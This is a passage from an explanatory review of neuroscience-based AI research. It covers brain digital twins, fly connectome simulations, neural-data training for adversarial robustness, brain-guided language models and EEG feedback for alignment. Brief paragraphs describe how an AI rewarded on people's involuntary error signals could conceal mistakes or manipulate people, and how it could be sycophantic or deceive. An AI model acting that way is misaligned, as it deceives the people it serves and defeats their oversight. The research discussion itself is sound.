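For the core, "data" means recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so a laboratory could in principle collect 10,000 times as much by recording 100 times as many neurons for 100 times as long. If a core reached 50% with 2,000 neuron-hours, it would need about 20 million to reach 80%, six times as many as Mineault and colleagues found in open archives. This estimate extends a curve far beyond the single study behind it, and a better network design could reduce the total. Still, the size of the requirement explains why laboratories pool recordings from many animals. Each added neuron helps to train the core, and once the core is good, a new neuron needs only a readout.

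Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that a two- or three-hour session would then be enough for a good model of a neuron in the visual areas of a mouse or macaque. Models trained on OmniMouse, the mouse dataset mentioned earlier, likewise kept improving as data was added, while the benefit of making them larger levelled off.

### One core for many mice

The best-known attempt to pool recordings in this way is a model of the mouse visual cortex. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one core on more than 900 minutes of calcium imaging from eight mice watching natural videos. The recordings covered about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Separate parts of the model corrected for where each mouse was looking and accounted for its running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it was.

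The team then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. For comparison, it trained complete models from scratch on the same recordings. It scored both by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise.

On new natural videos, models with the shared core passed a score of 0.65 in every mouse with less than 30 minutes of training data, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with five kinds of stimulus absent from all the training data: photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

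Wang and colleagues also measured which orientation each neuron responded to most strongly, in both the mouse and the model, using about 30,000 neurons from three mice. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for orientation, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees. In a broader group, 43% of the neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees. Researchers could therefore run some standard experiments on the model and save their limited time with the live animal for others.

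The readout weights also contained information about anatomy, although the team had trained the model only on activity. A simple classifier given a neuron's 512 readout weights identified its visual area with 68% accuracy (25% by chance) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy (9% by chance). The team tested whether the classifier was only detecting depth, since cell types lie at different depths and images get noisier further down. The weights improved predictions even when the team supplied the depth separately.

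These scores still leave a lot unexplained. Squaring a score of 0.65, as Mineault and colleagues do to compare studies, gives a FEVE of roughly 42%. A FEVE of 80% would require a score of about 0.89. The model also covers only part of the visual system, in mice watching a screen with their heads fixed.

A twin can also predict responses well without processing images as the brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) analyzed the same model with methods neuroscientists use on brains. One arranges stimuli by how similarly the whole population responds to them, and another arranges neurons by how similarly they respond to the stimuli. The study found that the model predicts activity reasonably well but processes stimuli differently from the mouse, so it calls the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics. A researcher who studied this core to learn how mice see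 might therefore find mechanisms that mice don't use.

### A fly's motion detectors

Models built from a connectome reduce this problem, because each unit stands for a particular neuron or type of neuron. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits that flies use to detect motion. They combined partial wiring diagrams of the optic lobe into a repeating pattern and tiled it across the visual field. The model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

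The wiring did not show how quickly each neuron reacts, what its resting voltage is or how strong a single synapse is. The team assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, and that ten synapses between two types are twice as strong as five. It used data on neurotransmitters and receptors to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. These assumptions reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734.

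The team set those 734 values by training the network to estimate how objects move in video clips, not by fitting it to neural recordings. It chose this task on the theory that the real circuit evolved to do something similar. A small decoder translated the simulated activity into motion estimates, but it received only one moment of activity at a time, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion themselves. The team trained 50 versions of the network from the same wiring and concentrated on the ten that did best.

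It then compared the simulated neurons with results from 26 published studies. Visual neurons in flies usually respond more strongly either to brightening or to darkening. The typical prediction of the ten best networks matched this preference for all 32 cell types that experimenters had tested, and the best network matched it for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are the first to respond to motion in a particular direction. One clear mistake was that the simulated Tm4, a neuron that feeds into T5, responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

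The researchers did not use the earlier studies to train the model, but they knew the results when they designed it. Its predictions about untested neurons are therefore a stricter test. One such prediction is that five more cell types may respond to moving bright edges.

Lappalainen and colleagues also removed information from the model to see what mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the networks still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening well, but predicted responses to direction poorly. Lumping the 64 cell types into three broad groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as those with random values. This is another reason to label cell types in a connectome as well as trace the wiring.

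Researchers can also make predictions directly from the wiring, without training a network. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) analysed six other cell types in the fly's optic lobe and predicted that they respond to the orientation of nearby edges, which would help the fly recognise shapes. The predictions need recordings to confirm them.

### A simulation of the fly's whole brain

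The motion model covers one well-studied system and required extensive training. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a simpler model to simulate a much larger network of 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs while its voltage decays towards its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets.

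The model had only one free parameter, how much a single synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage. The other values came from earlier measurements, the connectome, and software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. The team could then activate a set of sensory neurons in the model and see which other neurons began to spike.

Hungry flies extend their proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, when they taste sugar. In the simulation, activating sugar-sensing neurons caused spikes in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest section of the proboscis. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 spiked in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

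In the most informative check, the team predicted whether activating each of 106 neuron types in the fly's feeding region would make MN9 spike. They then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies.

| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| No extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most types did nothing, so always predicting no extension would already have been right 87% of the time. But that approach would have missed all 14 types that trigger feeding, and the model identified 10 of them with only one false positive.

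Shiu and colleagues also predicted from their simulation that Ir94e neurons, a poorly understood group of taste neurons, discourage feeding but are too weak to stop it when there is a lot of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Two of the model's errors suggest what it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not the simulated ones. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it may work by reducing inhibition of the feeding circuit. In the model, all neurons are silent until something activates them, so there is no inhibition to reduce. A second neuron, Usnea, matters in real flies, but the model predicted no effect. When the team blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to produce neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, which the worm experiments had already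 shown to be important.

Feeding and antennal grooming, the team's other test case, are relatively simple responses to taste or touch. The model includes no learning and no internal states such as hunger. Its success with these responses is therefore weak evidence that a similar model could explain social behaviour.

### Giving the simulated fly a body

The original simulation did not include how a fly's movements change what it senses next. Several groups have since added simulated bodies. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025) describes a detailed virtual fly that walks and flies realistically. It is controlled by ordinary artificial neural networks trained to imitate the paths of real flies, so the study shows that the simulated body works but provides little information about the brain.

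*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) replaced such a controller with a network that has the same connections as a fly's brain, and trained it by reinforcement learning to move the virtual body. This network learned faster and performed better than networks with randomly rearranged connections, which suggests that the fly's wiring is well suited to controlling a fly's body. But training determined how signals pass along the connections, so the simulated neurons needn't behave like the real ones.

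Eon Systems, the San Francisco company that Shiu joined, instead kept the spiking brain model. In a demonstration in March 2026, it linked the model to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. The simulated brain influenced the body through a small number of neurons, which switched on or steered movement programs that other researchers had already built. Most details of the walk come from those programs, so a convincing walk provides little evidence about the brain model.

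A stricter test would compare the simulated neurons with recordings from flies performing the same behaviours, or silence the same neuron in the simulation and in real flies and compare how behaviour changes. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding, but nobody has yet done it for the full range of fly behaviour.

### Why one wiring diagram fits many models

Different combinations of the missing properties can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a neuron has ten equally strong synapses, and its response is their total strength times the input, minus a threshold. If each synapse has a strength of 0.2 and the threshold is 1, an input of 1 produces a response of 1. So does a strength of 0.3 with a threshold of 2. Telling the two apart requires another measurement, such as the response to an input of 2, which is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. In a brain, thousands of such unknowns can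 compensate for one another.

Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking networks are always underconstrained in this sense, even with the best available data on connections.

The 50 fly networks fell into three groups according to how they modeled T4c, a neuron that prefers upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The upward group performed best on the motion task, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's. Someone who judged the networks by performance alone could easily have chosen one with the wrong mechanism.

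A single measurement can rule out models that are also wrong about other neurons. When Lappalainen and colleagues discarded the networks with the wrong preference in T4c, the remaining networks also had the correct responses in Mi4 and Mi9, two of the neurons that feed into T4c.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how well wiring can predict neural activity. They used a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and gave a "student" network the same wiring but different neuron properties. When they trained the student to produce the teacher's overall output, it often succeeded even though its internal activity was quite different from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its activity usually matched too.

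The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mainly on how many independent patterns of activity the network produced, not on its total size. If the theory applies to real brains, recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons might be enough to constrain a model of the worm, given the earlier estimate of about 30 such patterns in the animal. Microscopes already record far more neurons than that. But the student and teacher followed similar equations, whereas a real neuron may do things that no setting of the model can reproduce. In the worm, for example, no adjustment of the connection strengths gave a good fit to the measured responses.

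Sparse wiring also reduces the ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and task. The typical correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. This is encouraging because brains are sparsely connected, but the networks were small and had no feedback loops.

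Perturbation experiments are another way to choose between models. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the fly's wiring as a starting estimate of how each neuron affects the others, then correcting that estimate with experiments that activate neurons. Activating neurons keeps unrecorded ones from distorting the result. Its analysis of the connectome also suggests that the fly's brain is made up largely of small, independent circuits. If so, experimenters could test one circuit at a time.

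### Forecasting activity in a fish

ZAPBench, the benchmark based on a recording of about 70,000 zebrafish neurons, instead tests how well a model predicts future brain activity. The model receives either the last 4 scans of the fish's brain (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes), and predicts every neuron's activity in the next 32 scans (about 29 seconds). The score is the average size of the errors, so lower is better.

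Lueckmann and colleagues tried several forecasting methods, and the best ones beat simple guesses such as repeating each neuron's average activity. Most of their models used one brightness trace per neuron, but one predicted the three-dimensional video of the brain directly, which preserved information about each neuron's position and surroundings. The video model was clearly better than the trace models when given only 4 scans of history, but much of that advantage disappeared with 256. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes an improved video model that outperformed the trace-based methods.

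Later the same year, a group at Google used a language model to write and improve forecasting programs automatically, and reported a new best result on ZAPBench in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*.

These scores are weak evidence about how the fish's brain works. Neural activity measured by calcium imaging changes slowly, so a model can do well over the first few scans by predicting little change. A model that only detects statistical patterns can also outscore one that represents the actual circuit. Once the fish's wiring diagram is complete, researchers will be able to run a better test by adding either the real wiring or a shuffled version to a model. If only the real wiring improves the forecasts, that would be good evidence that the model is using the circuit.

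### Predicting human brain scans

Digital twins of the human brain have to be fitted mainly to fMRI. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts the brain's response to films, speech and text. It passes the pictures, sound and words through existing AI models, then uses another network to convert those models' activations into predicted activity across the brain. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. An earlier version won a 2025 competition to predict scans of people watching films.

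According to Meta, TRIBE v2 can predict brain responses in people whose scans were not in the training data. Its developers also used it to simulate classic experiments, such as comparing responses to faces and places, and reproduced many of the known results. Such simulations could help researchers choose which experiments are worth the cost of scanning.

TRIBE v2 is much less useful for finding out how human perception works. It predicts voxels rather than neurons, and Mineault and colleagues note that many different models can explain fMRI data equally well. More importantly, its features come from AI models trained for other purposes. An altered picture that causes errors in the underlying vision model would probably also distort the predicted brain response, even if a person in the scanner noticed nothing. So TRIBE v2 may not be as robust as the people whose brain responses it predicts.

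### What a twin offers safety research

Researchers can inspect a digital twin as fully as any other artificial network. If the twin also shared the animal's resistance to misleading inputs, they could study its internal workings to find out where that resistance comes from.

For that to work, the twin has to stay accurate on inputs unlike its training data. The results with new stimuli in mice are encouraging, but drifting stripes and flashing dots are simple patterns. Adversarial examples are a harder test, because the twin may have weaknesses that the animal lacks.

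Experimenters can check this by testing the twin's predictions in the same animal. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a twin to design images for a set of neurons in a mouse, each image being the one the twin predicted would excite a given neuron most. They then showed the images to the same mouse, and the neurons responded more strongly to them than to comparison images. This procedure, known as an inception loop, tests the twin on synthetic images unlike photographs.

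A similar experiment could test robustness. Researchers would search for tiny changes to a photograph that greatly alter the twin's predicted responses, then show the animal both versions. If the real neurons responded in much the same way to both, the twin would have failed to reproduce the robustness that safety researchers wanted to study. If their responses changed as the twin predicted, the neurons themselves would be sensitive to such changes, and the animal's robustness would have to arise further along in its brain.

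## Experiments that train or steer AI with brain data

Engineers can train an AI model to represent images as an animal's recorded neurons do, then test whether it makes fewer errors when images are slightly changed. They can try this without understanding why the animal's vision resists such changes. Researchers have tried similar methods with speech, logic puzzles and human feedback. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds such projects, tells applicants that models informed by neuroscience "already show benefits for robustness and alignment". The evidence for robustness benefits is real but weaker than it first appears, and there is much less evidence for alignment benefits.

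### Matching a vision model to recorded neurons

Ordinary training penalises an image classifier only for giving wrong labels. To use neural data, researchers add a second penalty:

loss = label error + λ × mismatch with the neurons

The number λ determines how much the second penalty counts. One way to measure the mismatch is to compare how similarly the brain and the model each respond to pairs of images, a method also used with brain scans. Suppose a mouse's neural responses to photographs of a cat and a fox have a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, while the model's internal responses to the same pair have a similarity of 0.3. The squared difference, 0.25, goes into the penalty, and training pushes the model towards treating the two images as more alike.

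The animals see only ordinary pictures, and the researchers then test the trained model on altered ones. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes the change, trims anything that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. Mineault and colleagues collected the results of four early studies, which used recordings from V1 or from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area that helps recognise objects.

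| Neural data | How the model used it | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, 5,100 images | Matched the similarities between images | Random noise | 12.9 to 22.5 points |
| 188 macaque IT neurons, 2,880 images | Matched the overall structure of the responses | PGD | 9.6 to 20.9 points |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons, 450 textures and noise patterns | Fixed front end modelled on V1 | Strong PGD | 18.1 to 37.1 points |
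| 458 macaque V1 neurons, 24,075 images | Predicted the neurons' responses as a second task | Distorted images | 9.0 points |

Unlike the other methods, the front-end approach places a fixed stage of filters before an ordinary network. The filters' properties follow measurements of macaque V1, including the neurons' random variability.

Only the two PGD studies in the table tested the models against an adversary. Random noise and distortion are closer to the effects of bad weather on a camera image, and a model can handle both but still fail when someone searches for its weaknesses. The improvements on noise and distortion are mainly gains in capability, though better vision in fog would also make a self-driving car safer.

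Some of the attacks were also very weak. In the IT study's best result, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, allows changes about 16 times as large (4/255) in its usual test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

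### Why the gains mislead

Mineault and colleagues point out that most of these studies compared their models with undefended networks. Such networks can lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, so almost any obstacle to the attacker looks like a large improvement. The more useful comparison is with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images.

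A defence can also appear to work because the attack was weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on making the attacker's calculations unreliable, sometimes by adding randomness. With better attacks, they broke six completely and one partly. The V1 front end also adds randomness, so it needs especially thorough tests. Its developers did adapt their attacks to account for the randomness.

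Better defences would still be valuable, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects networks only partly. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small photographs, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and are still less robust than people. They cite a projection that human-level robustness on ImageNet would take several orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. If brain recordings could replace even part of that computation, they might be worth their cost.

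But human behaviour is a cheaper source of similar information. In the ClickMe project, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for identifying the object, and researchers trained vision models to rely on the same parts. The models came to depend less on fine, fragile detail and resisted some adversarial attacks better. They also matched neurons in IT better, although they had not been trained on neural recordings. Other researchers asked people which pictures in a set were most alike. Models tuned on those answers learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. A study that trains models on recordings from monkey neurons should therefore show that the recordings help more than clicks, similarity judgements and adversarial training do.

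### A simulated brain as the teacher

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to investigate why brain responses to unaltered pictures might protect a model from altered ones. An artificial network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. They made the teacher robust by adversarial training, then trained student networks on simple, computer-generated shapes based on handwritten digits. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match the similarities between the teacher's internal responses to unaltered examples.

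With the smallest training set, the accuracy of the students under attack was as follows.

| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher therefore provided 17 of the 23 points that adversarial training did, probably because the teacher's responses show which features it relies on, and a student that uses the same features gains some of its robustness. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by up to one point. By the roadmap's estimate, gaining a point in the usual way would take roughly twice the computation. The students that matched the teacher also did better on unaltered examples, so their capability rose along with their robustness.

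The simulation is a favourable case because the students could be compared with every unit in the teacher, without measurement error, whereas the macaque studies used a few hundred neurons at most. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, Mineault and colleagues added noise to the teacher's activity. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

A digital twin could help by predicting each neuron's response without the noise, as one did in the mouse study in the first table. This works only if the twin keeps the animal's robustness, so Mineault and colleagues want recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images. To their knowledge, nobody had trained a network at large scale purely to imitate neurons and then tested it with adversarial attacks.

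### Robustness studies since the roadmap

Studies of people give some support to the idea. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used human EEG as an extra training signal and found small but consistent improvements. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) aligned a late layer of each network with one of seven successive areas in the human visual system. Networks guided by later areas were more robust than those guided by earlier ones. The paper also argues that this robustness is a separate effect from the networks' reliance on coarse shapes over fine detail.

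The steady improvement from area to area is hard to explain if the brain data only add random noise during training. But later visual areas carry more information about what an object is, so their activity may work like a richer set of labels. If so, researchers could get much of the benefit by asking people which pictures are similar, without scanning their brains.

Other recent work has tested the converse, whether strong defences make a model more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained models from RobustBench with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. The models were highly consistent with one another but had little in common with the monkeys' neural responses. This suggests that adversarial training and evolution may produce robustness in different ways.

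*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reached a different result with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common form. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched human fMRI data better than the ordinary version and made it easier to identify which picture a person had seen. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) likewise reports that robust models resemble the brain in a way that standard models do not.

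The disagreement probably comes in part from how researchers measure resemblance. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes Hoak and colleagues' study of 118 vision models. More human-like models tended to resist attacks better, but the relationship depended on the measure. A model may also withstand tiny changes to an image and still group objects differently from people, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates.

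In none of these comparisons did a model trained on recordings beat a strong defence on a standard test, which is the result the roadmap called for. If brains and adversarial training protect vision in different ways, combining brain data with adversarial training could work better than either alone. The main evidence for this so far is the one-point gain in the simulation.

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* is unusual in directly studying a behaviour that worries safety researchers. It links a model's match with early visual cortex to its resistance to sycophantic manipulation, in which a user pressures the model into agreeing with something false. This link doesn't show that training on brain data causes the resistance, because models that match the visual cortex well may differ from others in many other ways.

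### Speech models and moral stories

Mineault and colleagues see brain data as a possible form of process supervision, which rewards a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. Developers already do this by having people check the steps of a model's mathematical argument. Brain recordings might provide similar supervision for judgements whose steps people can't write down.

The clearest success so far is in speech. In 2024, Omer Moussa and colleagues further trained three families of speech models to predict fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on the raw sound of speech and matched the brain's language areas better. They also improved at recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart, and were no worse at identifying individual speech sounds. These are gains in capability, and transcribing speech better does not make a system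 less likely to deceive people.

The roadmap cites only one attempt closer to values, in which researchers tuned language models on fMRI from people making moral judgements. The tuning showed no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small. They estimate that improving a large model would probably require at least tens of hours of recording from each person, and ideally hundreds, because the signal is noisy.

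A null result from so little data can't show whether the scans lack useful information or whether the models couldn't extract it. The scans also have to add something that a language model hasn't already learned from the many moral arguments in its training text. A useful first check would be to test whether adding the scans improves predictions of each participant's own verdicts. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the scans to improve a model's moral judgments.

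*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for recording the brain's valuation signals instead. It points to the ventral striatum, which is involved in predicting reward, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity reflects the value of a chosen action, the value of the rule a person is following, and their confidence in that rule. It suggests these signals could reveal how people form preferences, while today's ratings record only the outcome. It also acknowledges that there appears to be little research on training AI with such higher-level signals.

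### Steering language models with scans of people solving puzzles

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026), from Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, is the most ambitious attempt to improve a language model with brain data. The team used an open dataset of people solving logic puzzles in an fMRI scanner. The puzzles contain made-up words, so nobody can answer from general knowledge. In a typical puzzle, participants might read that all trins are old, all old things are green and Pam is a trin, then judge whether it follows that Pam is green. After excluding seven participants for poor or incomplete data, the team had scans from ten adults and 70 usable puzzles.

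For each person, the team fitted a linear model that predicts the scan from the language model's activations on the same puzzle:

predicted scan = W × activations + b

W is a table of weights and b is a constant. The team then took puzzles that the language model got wrong and the person got right. They calculated how to change the model's activations so that the predicted scan (leaving out b) would be more similar to the person's real scan, and shifted the activations in that direction, up to a fixed limit.

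This corrected every wrong answer in six models, but each puzzle has only two possible answers, so any push that changes a wrong answer makes it right. The program also checked the answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was correct, which required the answer key. The scans did contribute something, because the method corrected significantly fewer answers within the same limits when the team replaced the scans with random data or pushed the activations in random directions.

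In a stricter test, the team averaged the directions that had worked and applied the result to puzzles outside the original set, without using the answers to those puzzles. Four of the six models improved. The others did not, perhaps because they had made too few mistakes to learn from.

The team also used the method in training, fine-tuning ten models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) either on the correct answers alone or on the answers plus a reward for activations that matched the scans. Adding the scans raised accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds by an average of 2.2 points (range 0.5 to 6.4).

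The gain of "up to 13%" in the abstract comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a different kind of logic problem. Its best result in five runs was 83.7% with the scans and 70.5% with answers alone. The best runs partly reflect luck, so the 2.2-point average gain is a better measure of the method's effect. Xiao and colleagues also obtained consistent gains with Human Connectome Project scans of people comparing the features of pictures, so the result doesn't depend on a single dataset.

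As in the vision studies, the baseline may be too weak. The models trained on the 70 puzzles from the scanner, but a program can generate thousands more with correct answers, and the team used one to create its test set. The experiment doesn't show that scans would still help a model trained on those thousands of puzzles. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. One of the models scored 97.1% on the original puzzles before any tuning, above the human average of 86.4%.

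It is also unclear what a closer match with the brain changes inside a model. A separate study of 17 language models, described in ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026), found that the components that best matched people's EEG during a pattern puzzle were not the ones that mattered most for solving it.

Xiao and colleagues measured only whether the models reasoned correctly. Better reasoning can help an AI system notice that a plan would hurt someone, or help it make a harmful plan work. Xiao and colleagues suggest theory of mind as a future target, but an AI system could also use theory of mind to deceive people.

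### Using the brain's response to mistakes

EEG is too blurred to show how someone reasons, but it can detect some quick reactions. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, the voltage at the scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers call this an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that because the response is automatic, a person can give a robot feedback by watching it, without stopping the task to press a button. However, many earlier systems reduced the signal to "error" or "no error", which discarded the decoder's uncertainty, and they often needed recalibrating for each user.

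In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder estimates the probability that an observer would see a robot's latest action as a mistake. The system converts this into a reward:

reward = task reward + α × feedback from EEG

The weight α determines how much the observer's reaction counts.

| Weight on EEG (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
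| 0 (no EEG) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The study offers tentative evidence that using EEG made the robot more capable, but no evidence that it made the robot safer. At the best setting, the robot succeeded more often than it did without EEG. At the highest setting, it did worse than without EEG, so relying too much on the signal can harm performance. Success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, which makes it risky to pick the best of five settings after seeing the scores. Collisions, the closest thing here to a safety measure, showed no clear trend and were lowest at the setting where the robot succeeded least.

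Averages can also hide individual decisions that EEG makes worse. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) proposes measuring the benefit separately for each decision:

gain = error without EEG − error with EEG

Suppose a robot assigns 80% probability to the right interpretation of a scene, and adding EEG lowers this to 60%. A standard measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. By this measure, the error rises from 0.22 to 0.51, so the gain from EEG is −0.29. The robot still chooses correctly, so counting right answers would miss the increase in error. A second measure compares the EEG from that moment with EEG shuffled at random between samples, to check whether the benefit depends on using the matching EEG. For safety, the effect in individual cases matters more than the average, because a robot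 that is usually helpful may still do serious harm on the one occasion when the signal misleads it.

A newer system is designed to identify which kind of mistake a person has noticed. In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean university, announced Neural Value Alignment, developed with Microsoft Research Asia. If someone wants water, a robot that fetches coffee has the wrong goal, while one that walks to a distant tap when there is a bottle on the table has the right goal but an unexpected method. The researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks and found different patterns for the two kinds of mistake, plus a third when both occurred. They trained a deep network to tell the patterns apart. After a goal error, the system searches again for what the person wants, and after a method error, it keeps the goal and changes its approach.

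In simulations, the system adapted faster than existing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. It also did better than versions that used only one of the two signals or only the person's behaviour. Identifying which part of an instruction the AI got wrong is a specification problem, so this work is closer to alignment than faster robot learning is. But simulated users do not get tired, blink or get distracted. A trial with real people should also include a version in which the user can say "wrong drink", because speech conveys the same distinction with far less equipment.

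### Thorsten Zander's claim

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that reads a person's mental state without any effort from the user. He co-founded Zander Labs, which develops such devices, so he has a commercial interest in their success. In a podcast interview from April 2026, presented in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls his group's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem".

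His argument starts from a real weakness in current training, the small amount of feedback that human raters provide. A headset could record a person's responses continuously and might pick up discomfort that a rater wouldn't bother to report. These responses would also be harder to fake than a rating because they are largely involuntary.

However, a person's quick reaction can differ from what they value on reflection. A patient may recoil from an accurate diagnosis and later be grateful for it, or enjoy flattery and later wish the adviser had been blunt. Ratings have this problem too, but a rater can stop and think, whereas an error-related potential arises before the person has had time to reflect. It also depends on what the person expected, so a correct but surprising answer may produce one while a familiar falsehood does not.

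A bigger difficulty for Zander's claim is that a person's brain can't signal an error the person hasn't noticed. For example, a reviewer who misses a well-hidden security flaw in thousands of lines of AI-written code will have no reaction to it. More capable systems will produce more work that people can't fully check, so this feedback will be weakest for the systems that are hardest to align. People would still need methods for finding hidden errors, so it is hard to see how brain signals could be the only promising approach.

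Noise is a lesser obstacle because developers can average it out. If a decoder is right 70% of the time and five people watch the same action, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, provided the decoder's errors are independent across people. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as when the decoder responds to surprise instead of wrongness.

Training on the signal could also encourage manipulation. A system that earns reward when people show no error response can succeed by avoiding mistakes, by concealing them, or by gradually teaching people to expect them. Companies could use the same headsets to find out which posts or advertisements affect people before they have had time to think. Because these responses are involuntary, they are hard for users to fake or withhold. In his interview, Zander warns that regulation alone is unlikely to prevent social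 networks from exploiting unconscious reactions.

A more modest use of error responses would avoid some of these problems. An assistant could treat one as a reason to ask, "Is this what you meant?", rather than as a command or a reward. The user would have a chance to think, and a false alarm would waste a few seconds. Researchers could test the stronger claim by collecting EEG, ratings and written explanations from the same people, then asking them a week later which of the AI's answers they still approved of. If EEG improved predictions of those later judgments after accounting for the ratings and explanations, it would give developers information about people's values that they could not get more easily by asking.

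## Brain and AI comparisons as tests of interpretability methods

How researchers measure the resemblance between a model and a brain matters for interpretability as well as for robustness. Researchers could check an explanation of one against the other if a high score meant that the two compute in the same way, but it often means much less.

### Three measures of similarity

In linear prediction, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a model, then predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the model's unit activations. They test the prediction on new pictures and score it by the share of variation in the neuron's responses that it explains.

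Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares lists of differences, as described earlier for brain scans, and needs no fitted weights. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between two pictures as 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns they produce. The score is the correlation between the brain's list of differences and the model's.

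Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares whole patterns. Researchers first subtract each neuron's or unit's average response. They put the brain's responses in a table X, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, and the model's in a similar table Y. Then

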